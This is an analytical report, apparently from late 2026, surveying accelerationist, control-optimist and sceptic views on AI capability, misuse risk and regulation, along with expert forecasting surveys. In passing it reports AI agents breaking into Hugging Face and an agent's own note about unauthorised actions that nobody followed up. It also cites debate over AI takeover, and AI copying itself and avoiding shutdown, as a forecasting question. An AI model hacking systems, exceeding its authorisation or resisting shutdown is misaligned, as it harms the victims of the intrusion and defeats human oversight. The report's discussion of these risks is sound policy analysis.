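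"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" argues against slowing AI down mainly on the grounds that people would die whom AI could have saved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will lead to treatments that save 100,000 people a year. A four-month delay would then lead to about 33,000 deaths. To prevent at least that many on average, the delay would have to lower the probability of an attack that kills a million people by about 3.3 percentage points, or of one that kills 100 million by about 0.03 points. Andreessen is right to count the deaths caused by delay. But only measures that delay useful research would cause them, and a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses would delay very little of that research.

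Andreessen also distrusts regulation for a more specific reason. He says that officials in the Biden administration told him not to fund AI start-ups, because two or three large companies would run the industry under close government control. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes his account, which is one side's recollection. Morrow and Mascorro point out in *The Most Powerful Tech Billionaire You've Never Heard Of* that the manifesto's list of enemies includes "risk management", but also regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels. His firm would lose money if only a few large companies could build AI, and it has made the largest disclosed political donations of the current election cycle, more than $115 million, according to Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026).

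Investors in this camp welcome some kinds of government involvement. The Los Angeles Times reports that a speaker at an event Andreessen Horowitz helped organise in October 2026 promoted $13.5 billion in planned American military spending on autonomous systems and AI as an investment opportunity.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, gave accelerationism a more philosophical basis. In 2022, writing as "Beff Jezos", he and another pseudonymous author set out *effective accelerationism* (e/acc). They argued that physical systems tend to organise themselves in ways that capture and use more energy, that life and intelligence result from this tendency, and that people should help it along by building more intelligence. Verdon has also argued that the market will favour reliable AI systems.

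Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that people should want the result, since cancer also captures energy and grows. Effective accelerationism has no particular attachment to biological life, so it could succeed in a future without human beings. The market argument is more practical, but attackers are also customers who want reliable models. The thermodynamic argument is too general to yield an estimate of the risk from cyberattacks or biological weapons.

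Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI and started Mechanize in April 2025 to automate all work. That month, Besiroglu and Erdil appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an episode whose title put human-level AI 30 years away. They doubted that clever software alone could cause an explosion of progress, because automating an economy also takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and equipment. They welcomed a far more radical future than Sacks described, but expected it later than most AI companies do.

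Their essay later that year, *The future of AI is already written*, argued that nobody can choose whether full automation happens. Civilisations that had no contact with each other invented many of the same things, which suggests that technology develops once the conditions for it exist. On this view, people can only decide whether to bring automation about sooner.

The historical argument is plausible about the eventual outcome, but it gives no reason to ignore the timing. A head start can spare defenders much of the damage even if attackers are certain to get the capability, as in the earlier worked example on software flaws. The essay is about labour and economic growth and offers no comparable estimate for cyberattacks or biological misuse.

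### Belrose, Pope and Buterin: control and defence

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope expect AI to surpass human abilities and think people can keep it under control. In their November 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argue mainly that developers have far more influence over an AI system than parents or governments have over people. Developers can read and change every number inside the system, test copies of it in thousands of situations, and adjust it directly whenever it does something wrong. Belrose and Pope also argue that each controllable generation can help control the next.

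People can have access to the numbers without understanding them, and a future system might learn in ways that today's training methods don't cover. Even if control is technically easy, it may fail because a company doesn't check. During the Hugging Face incident, for example, nobody at OpenAI followed up an agent's own note about unauthorised actions.

Belrose and Pope were writing about AI takeover, and their argument is much less reassuring about human attackers. If AI systems are easy to control, a terrorist with an open-weight model can control it too. Belrose also argued in 2023 that a government-enforced pause would backfire, partly because safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on and partly because development would move to less careful countries. These objections to a general pause don't rule out measures such as DNA screening.

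Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, treats misuse as a central concern. His essay *My techno-optimism*, also from November 2023, proposed *defensive accelerationism*, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. He recommended cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases and faster vaccines to protect against biological threats, and software that programmers can mathematically prove correct to improve cybersecurity. Much of this resembles the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, but Buterin is more worried that AI could end humanity.

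In January 2025 he suggested going further if defence isn't enough, by making companies and users liable for harm and preparing a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Such a system would require special hardware and international cooperation, and its operator would hold the kind of centralised power he wants to avoid. Defensive technology is also hard to fund, because everyone benefits from clean air and secure software but few people want to pay for them. Defenders had so little spare capacity in October 2026 that firms ran out of staff.

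Buterin's case also shows how loosely people use these labels. In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that the research Sacks relied on names Buterin, who invented defensive accelerationism, among the funders of work on existential risk.

### The camps compared

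| Camp | View of capability | View of danger | Preferred role of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Language models are useful but will not reach human-level intelligence | Security problems are fixable; the main danger is that a few companies control information | Regulate uses that affect people's rights, leave research and open models alone |
| Sacks | Strong progress and no takeoff (2025); speaks of superintelligence (late 2026) | Biological warnings hyped (2025); Mythos comparable to a cyber weapon (2026); fears central control and losing to China | Product liability and targeted rules, no approval agency |
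| Thierer and R Street | Their case does not depend on a forecast | Some misuse is real, but critics inflate threats and bans carry risks of their own | Soft law, self-regulation and precaution only in special cases |
| Andreessen | Very powerful, with large numbers of AI workers | AI has no motives of its own; criminals will misuse it, and AI can help stop them | Enforce existing criminal law, fund AI for defence |
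| Verdon | Intelligence will keep growing, and people should help it | Concentrated control is the main worry; no specific estimate of misuse | As little as possible |
| Mechanize's founders | Full automation of work, probably over decades | Their case concerns labour and growth, not misuse | Do not try to prevent automation |
| Belrose and Pope | Superhuman AI is possible and controllable | About a 1% chance of a takeover; the argument does not cover human attackers | No general pause |
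| Buterin | Possibly superintelligent, and soon | Takes extinction, cyberattack and biological threats seriously | Support defensive technology, impose liability and prepare an emergency brake |

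## What sceptics who favour regulation have said

Gary Marcus has a lower opinion of language models than Sacks or Andreessen does, and he wants the government to take some models off the market. These views are consistent, since governments already regulate many products because they don't work as their makers claim. Several other prominent critics of the AI industry also think that companies oversell their products and that governments regulate them too little, but they worry less about catastrophe than Marcus does.

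### Danger without understanding

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), Marcus argued that a system doesn't have to be clever to be dangerous. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and much of the writing about AI risk assumes that the serious danger starts there. Marcus thought language models had little to do with AGI, but he was worried about "mediocre AI" that is unreliable, widely used and connected to the outside world. He said harm depends less on intelligence than on power, which often comes from access, and gave the example of a foolish person with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world.

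Marcus blames agents' unreliability on a lack of understanding. He told Brangham and Norris that an agent instructed not to steal passwords doesn't grasp what the instruction means. It may obey most of the time and then fail without warning. Such a failure can do more harm than a chatbot's bad answer, because an agent with internet access may break into somebody's computer.

On this theory, danger can rise even as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model ignores an important instruction in one task out of 10,000 and that people give it 1,000 tasks a day. It will cause an incident about every ten days. Its successor is ten times as reliable, ignoring the instruction in one task out of 100,000, but people are so pleased with it that they give it 10 million tasks a day. It will cause about 100 incidents a day.

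Marcus is right that access multiplies harm, but he gives too little weight to ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network, while two newer models succeeded from the same starting position. Ability also leads to more access, because companies only connect an assistant to their email if it is useful.

Marcus's technical remedy is to make models reliable or, if developers can't, to return to *deterministic* AI, which always gives the same output for the same input. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) points out that no search engine or route planner has unexpectedly hacked a website. But those programs have narrow jobs and can't write attack code, which may explain their good record better than determinism does. A developer can also make a language model nearly deterministic by having it always choose the most probable next word, but it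 would then repeat the same mistake each time it received the same input.

The theory fits accidents better than deliberate attacks. Marcus has worried about criminals and terrorists since 2023, when he quoted a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that language models would make fraudulent messages faster to write and more convincing. That danger arises when the model works well. A perfectly reliable model would be more useful to a criminal unless it also refused reliably, and someone with an open-weight copy can remove the refusals. In biology, unreliability offers some protection, since wrong advice was one of the things that held back the beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial.

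### An agency, binding standards and a recall

Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked for a federal agency that would review AI systems before release, monitor them in use and recall flawed ones, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. He compared the pre-release review to the Food and Drug Administration's safety reviews. He also suggested that the world might need a neutral international body for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

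Such an agency could address both catastrophic scenarios if it tested for them, since it would see a model before the public did. But it would have no power over a foreign company that posts its model online for anyone to download.

Senator Josh Hawley objected at the hearing that agencies usually end up serving the industries they oversee, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. He reprinted the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) because Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale were now presenting liability as an alternative to regulation. Marcus wants both regulation and liability, as aviation has. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, supported him and noted that the United States applies standards, verification, incident reporting and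 liability to cars, planes, drugs and finance.

Marcus has the better argument about catastrophes, because courts award damages only after the harm is done. But he has since given a reason to share Hawley's worry about regulatory capture. In September 2026 he complained that the White House was too close to OpenAI to act against it. Officials that close to a company might also choose the people who approve its products.

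After the attack on Hugging Face, Marcus proposed binding rules of good practice that change as the technology does. He told Brangham and Norris that financial firms already work this way. An AI company would have to monitor its agents and make sure its sandboxes work. Marcus said a company that neglected these duties and caused harm should face criminal liability.

Criminal liability is hard to apply to AI because most crimes require a particular state of mind. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a discussion on 13 October in which lawyers and other experts listed the difficult cases: a user who deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, an open model that several parties have modified, and harm that nobody intended. Marcus's proposal partly avoids this problem, because a prosecutor might only have to prove that the company skipped a required precaution and that harm followed, not that anyone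 intended an attack.

A bill in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act, has a similar aim. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October. Under the bill, the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability for hacking, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The experts at the October panel also discussed compulsory insurance, based on the American law for nuclear accidents, so that victims could still be paid if the company couldn't cover all the damage.

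In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) responded to news of another incident at Anthropic by calling for a temporary recall of such agents, "just like a car with defective brakes". A car recall works because the manufacturer knows roughly who has the cars, and the owners want working brakes. Anthropic could switch off agents that run on its own servers, but nobody can recall a downloaded model, and a criminal wouldn't return one. The recall would also have taken agents away from defenders during Black October, and it would not have stopped anyone from asking an ordinary chatbot for help with a virus.

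### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Marcus's view of the risk of human extinction has hardly changed. In June 2023 he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", according to Taipei Times (2023). In a 2025 book review he argued that people are too widespread, genetically varied and resilient for machines to wipe out. He repeated this in a September 2026 essay and summed up his view as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". (*P(doom)* is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone or nearly everyone.) In the same essay he called the risk of catastrophe real, giving examples such as AI-generated pathogens and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

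In 2025 Marcus's emphasis shifted to money. Interviewed just after GPT-5 came out for *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he called the model "underwhelming". Investors valued nearly 500 AI start-ups at $2.7 trillion, and Marcus guessed that the whole sector earned about $25 billion a year, so on his rough figures the valuations were over 100 times annual revenue. He thought people had mistaken fluent text for humanlike intelligence and had therefore expected larger models to solve everything.

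In April 2026 Gary Marcus still called the alarm over Mythos Preview overblown, but by the end of August he accepted that AI systems were becoming more powerful. On 5 October he warned that AI would cost human lives and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

His demands changed more. He had already signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That letter concerned future models, but in the autumn of 2026 he wanted companies to withdraw products that customers were already using, and to stop building, or at least deploying, systems that nobody could trust. He had also lost faith in Congress, where nothing substantial had come to a vote since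 his testimony, so he urged the public to boycott generative AI. When asked about China, he said the United States should make a deal with it.

Marcus's forecasts about harm have held up better than his forecasts about ability. In a 2023 TIME article, *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, he warned that AutoGPT, an early agent that could write code and use the internet, might have drastic and hard-to-predict security consequences. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But he had also argued in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was "hitting a wall", and the results of 2026 are strong evidence against that. He can reply that developers overcame the limits of deep learning partly by adding other machinery, such as loops that make an agent keep trying. That may vindicate his theory, but it doesn't make an attack by such an agent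 any less harmful.

### An unprofitable technology can still be dangerous

On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. The same day, Marcus (2026) wrote in his newsletter that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". Two weeks earlier, he had warned readers that AI agents were hitting American banks. These claims are consistent because AI could fail to earn back what it costs and still be able to do dangerous things.

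Marcus links AI's technical weaknesses to its financial ones. In *the ai bubble is all over now baby*, he argued that language models can't be reliable because they lack an internal model of how the world works, and that "without reliability, profits are limited". This makes sense for an ordinary business. If an agent processes 10,000 invoices and gets 90% right, someone has to find and correct 1,000 mistakes.

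An agent too unreliable for an accountant to buy could still be worth a lot to a criminal. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra against AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168. If an agent at that price per attempt succeeded against real companies only one time in ten, each break-in would cost the attacker about $1,700, much less than many ransom demands.

The reasons investors gave for selling also had little to do with what models can do. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a* (2026) attributes the fall in tech stocks to fears that Democrats would slow data-centre construction, and to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity it expected the United States to add in 2028. That might slow the development of future models,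 but it would not make existing ones less capable. AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than four weeks after the fall.

The month's events were mixed evidence even about money. *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that the seven largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in about six weeks, but that Anthropic raised $91 billion in its initial public offering. Marcus first warned of a possible bubble in August 2023 and three years later, in *Two ways it might all fall apart* (2026), still expected a collapse "sooner or later". Because that forecast has no deadline, there is no date at which anyone could call it wrong.

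A financial collapse could make some risks worse. A company that runs short of money may cut its safety staff or neglect its monitoring. If it keeps selling its models below cost to attract customers, its investors in effect subsidise every user, including criminals.

Doubts about AI's benefits can also be a reason to regulate it. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) cited deepfakes, phishing and the break-ins of October, along with an economist's argument that many of the promised gains had not appeared. He thought one could easily argue that generative AI had done more harm than good so far. Such doubts weaken Andreessen's case against delay, because slowing AI down gives up less if its benefits are small. In the earlier invented example, a four-month delay had to lower the chance of an attack that kills a million people by 3.3 percentage points to be worthwhile.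 If AI saves 1,000 lives a year instead of 100,000, a reduction of 0.033 points is enough.

### Catastrophe as advertising

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further than Marcus in *The AI Con* (2025). They describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text, and "AI" as a marketing term that makes very different kinds of automation look like one powerful technology. In their view, people who promise that AI will save the world and people who warn that AI will end it both help to sell it by telling the public that it is immensely powerful.

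Their argument reached a new audience in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She meant that journalists believe industry insiders, whether hopeful or frightened, and treat outside critics as a token opposition. In the same article, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned that rules designed around "a future fantasy" would distract governments from the technology that already exists.

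Bender is right that building language models doesn't make someone an authority on how societies respond to disasters. Neither Coxon's job at Anthropic nor his motives are more than weak evidence about whether his prediction is correct. Vaccine makers gain when people fear a disease, but doctors determine whether it is dangerous by studying patients. People outside the AI companies have done some of the equivalent work on cyberattacks. AISI ran its own tests, and Hugging Face detected the intruder before OpenAI had admitted anything. The charge of advertising is stronger in biology, where much of the evidence on skilled users comes from the developers.

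The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Those who read about existential threats from AI became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but it can't show whether legislators with a crowded timetable, or newspapers with limited space, also attend to both.

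The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, has turned similar criticisms into a policy programme. In 2023 it published *Zero Trust AI Governance* with two other advocacy groups, asking governments to enforce existing laws immediately, set clear prohibitions, and make companies prove that their systems are not harmful. The last demand is stricter than much of what safety researchers ask for, and it would cover cyberattack and biological misuse even though neither risk prompted it. But no test can prove a model harmless. For example, Active Site's trial of 153 people couldn't rule out that AI had more than doubled beginners' success rate. Regulators would have to either block every frontier model or decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

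Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and AI Now's chief AI scientist, argued with two co-authors in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the focus on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from how armed forces already use AI, such as for surveillance and choosing targets. They suggested that governments may need to keep commercial models and personal data out of military systems. Mistakes in those systems can kill civilians now, so it would be hard to justify treating them as a lesser concern than bioterrorism. But keeping commercial models out of military systems would not stop a private attacker from using a downloaded one. The planning trials of early 2024 gave Khlaaf and her colleagues some reason to call biological misuse hypothetical, but models have improved a lot since then.

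### Karl Bode and the missing regulators

The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) responded to Coxon with the most scathing version of the argument about distraction, in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*. He wrote that there is no evidence that software is about to gain human-level awareness and kill everyone. He thinks the press prefers this story to a deadlier one, which is that the American agencies meant to protect the public no longer function. He complained that journalists covering the alarm hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation.

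Part of this criticism does not apply to the posts that Prospect quotes, in which Coxon warned about self-improving superintelligence and did not mention awareness. Software could cause a disaster without being aware of anything, as Marcus has argued for years.

Bode rejects predictions of extinction, but he accepts much of the case for precaution against misuse, more than his title suggests. He thinks criminals may use AI agents to develop biological weapons or bring down an energy grid, the two scenarios this report covers, and he accepts that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast. If he is right about the regulators, the case for precaution is stronger, because a country with weak agencies is less able to prevent an attack or recover from one.

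### Remedies in common and their limits

In 2023, Marcus argued against having to choose between addressing present and future harms. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he wrote, but that is no reason to stop working on sepsis. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, he noted that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, disagreed about whether such networks understand anything but were converging on what to do. The comparison with medicine ignores limited resources, since an inspector working on one problem isn't working on the other, although some measures address both.

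Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* dismisses talk of extinction but calls for criminal penalties if an AI system hacks a city's traffic controls or falsifies drug trial results. The author would welcome sensible regulation but doesn't trust the current administration to provide it, and so looks to state prosecutors and civil suits. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that a California law, AB 316, already prevents a company sued over harm from AI from arguing that the AI acted by itself. The company can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

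Audits for ordinary and catastrophic harms have less in common than liability rules do. The same law could give inspectors access to a model used to deny insurance claims and to a model that writes exploits, and could require both developers to report incidents. But inspectors would need medical records and statisticians to check whether an insurer wrongly refuses to cover treatment, and a simulated network and skilled hackers to check for exploit development. An agency staffed only for the first kind of audit might approve a model that can break into a hospital's computer systems.

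Neither kind of sceptic has a good answer to an attacker who runs an open-weight model in private. Marcus's standards would bind companies that follow the law, and AI Now's burden of proof would apply to companies that seek permission. After an attack, a court might be able to hold only the attacker responsible. The measures that would still help are those that protect the targets, such as faster software repairs and screening of DNA orders. These measures need working agencies, which Bode thinks the country has lost. The new screening policy, for instance, depends on a federal institute that may lack the money to do its part.

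## Surveys and forecasts of beliefs about AI and policy

Gary Marcus doubts that language models understand anything and wants strict rules for them, while Marc Andreessen expects large numbers of AI workers and wants few new rules. Surveys are needed to show how common such combinations are, since famous commentators often became famous by holding unusual views. The surveys would have to ask the same people how capable they think AI is, how dangerous they think it is, and what the government should do, and few ask all three questions. The closest ones suggest that people's estimates of AI's capability are only loosely related to how concerned they are, and they provide very little evidence on whether either affects support for safety rules.

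### Sceptics who expect powerful AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made one of the most thorough attempts to find out why people disagree about AI risk. In the spring of 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

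Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of the worried participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

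The two groups agreed that AI would become very powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that level, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. Someone can therefore expect AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work this century and still put the risk of catastrophe near one in a thousand.

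Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. This average can hide a large effect, because it would also be 5% if one answer had a one in ten chance and halved the gap, while the other changed nothing.

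Near-term economic effects and progress in many ordinary capabilities mattered even less to either side. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views more than theoretical arguments would. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have seen in 2023. FRI picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so their answers can't show how common either view is.

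### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a broader group of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and said when, if ever, people should build AGI. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

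Field found two clusters of beliefs about AI. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an *uncontrollable agent* expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control. The tool group wanted AGI sooner than the agent group did.

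People can see AI as a tool without thinking it is weak. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, for example, expect AI to surpass people and remain under control. The survey statement closest to a pure judgement of capability was that existing methods can produce AGI. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 out of 5 on it, academics 2.40 and industry staff 2.29. Safety researchers were also much less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, averaging 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. These results fit the idea that people who expect less from current AI worry less, but the sample included at most about ten safety researchers.

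Forty-two percent agreed with another statement, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". This combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, so someone who expects AGI in five years and someone who expects it in 50 but is already worried would both have to disagree.

Many skeptics of catastrophic risk still took it seriously. While 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

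Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Some of the correlations were also weak. Familiarity with another safety term accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers about whether the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

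The survey included a small experiment that avoids this problem. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, then asked the same questions again. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. About 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

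### Experts who underestimated progress

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional (at the 90th percentile) on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

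That definition is demanding, so a forecast of 2050 doesn't imply a low opinion of AI. Over nine months, the experts' average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 also rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8.

Even so, the panel's forecasts have tended to be too low, at least for benchmark scores. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in late 2025 about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied under the article that the 33% came from solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had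 together already solved three. That makes the jump look smaller, but the forecast was still too low.

Other results also suggest that experts underestimate AI progress. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. FRI also ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants in 2022. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions, on AI and other subjects, and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress.

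### Why a wrong capability forecast doesn't settle the risk

An estimate of AI risk depends on both how capable AI will become and how likely a catastrophe is at each level of capability. If experts underestimate AI's progress on a benchmark, that is evidence about how well they predict capability, but it does not by itself show that they underestimate the danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, in May and June 2026, separated the two. It asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put this probability at 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

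Suppose someone accepts those two figures, 2% risk with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If they give rapid progress a 10% chance and treat all other outcomes as slow progress, their overall risk estimate is 2.8%. If test results persuade them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, their estimate should rise to 6%. A sceptic might instead put the risk at 0.1% with slow progress and 0.2% with rapid progress. The same correction to the capability forecast raises the sceptic's estimate only from 0.11% to 0.15%.

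A person's errors can also cancel out. Someone who underestimated AI may also have overestimated attackers or underestimated defenders. An expert who was wrong about LiveCodeBench should become less confident in their views about AI in general, but the size of the correction depends on the threat, because a programming benchmark is more relevant to cyberattacks than to biological weapons.

The panel's answers also show that "concern" covers more than one opinion:

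| Median forecast or share of respondents | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Chance by 2050 that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Superforecasters expected the fastest progress, and were both the most optimistic about AI's overall effect and the most likely to expect a major accident or attack. The public expected the slowest progress and the fewest disasters, yet was the most pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. The relationship between capability estimates and concern therefore depends on which kind of concern a survey measures. These comparisons are between groups, and the pattern among individuals within each group could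 differ.

The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI's dangerous capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% if organisations carried on as before. For roughly the same period, FRI's median expert gave only 1%, even with rapid progress. But according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the Delphi study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale. That is a much lower threshold than FRI's, which is the death of a tenth of humanity. The Delphi figure is also an average, which a few very worried respondents can pull up, while FRI reports medians.

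### Beliefs about AI and support for policy

The Delphi experts connected danger with policy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists among the study's implications that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement. FRI's panel instead predicted what governments would do. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, but this forecast doesn't show whether the experts would welcome such a restriction.

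For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave the probability of slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, predicted the economic results of each, and said whether they supported six policies. All six were economic, such as retraining for displaced workers, so the study can't show who would support testing models before release.

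The main result from Karger and colleagues still bears on deflationary assessments. Economists disagreed about growth in 2030 mostly because they disagreed about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Those disagreements made up 16.1% of the total variation in their forecasts, compared with 0.3% for disagreements about how capable AI would be. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios bundled robots with software, so two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different capabilities. Some of the 16.1% could therefore be disagreement about capability.

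Economists and the public also differed much more in their support for the policies than in their beliefs about AI. The average economist gave rapid progress a 14.0% chance, and the average member of the public gave it 18.1%. Yet 13.7% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. The four-point gap in expectations is unlikely to explain the 43-point gap in support, and economists' views on wages and public spending probably explain more.

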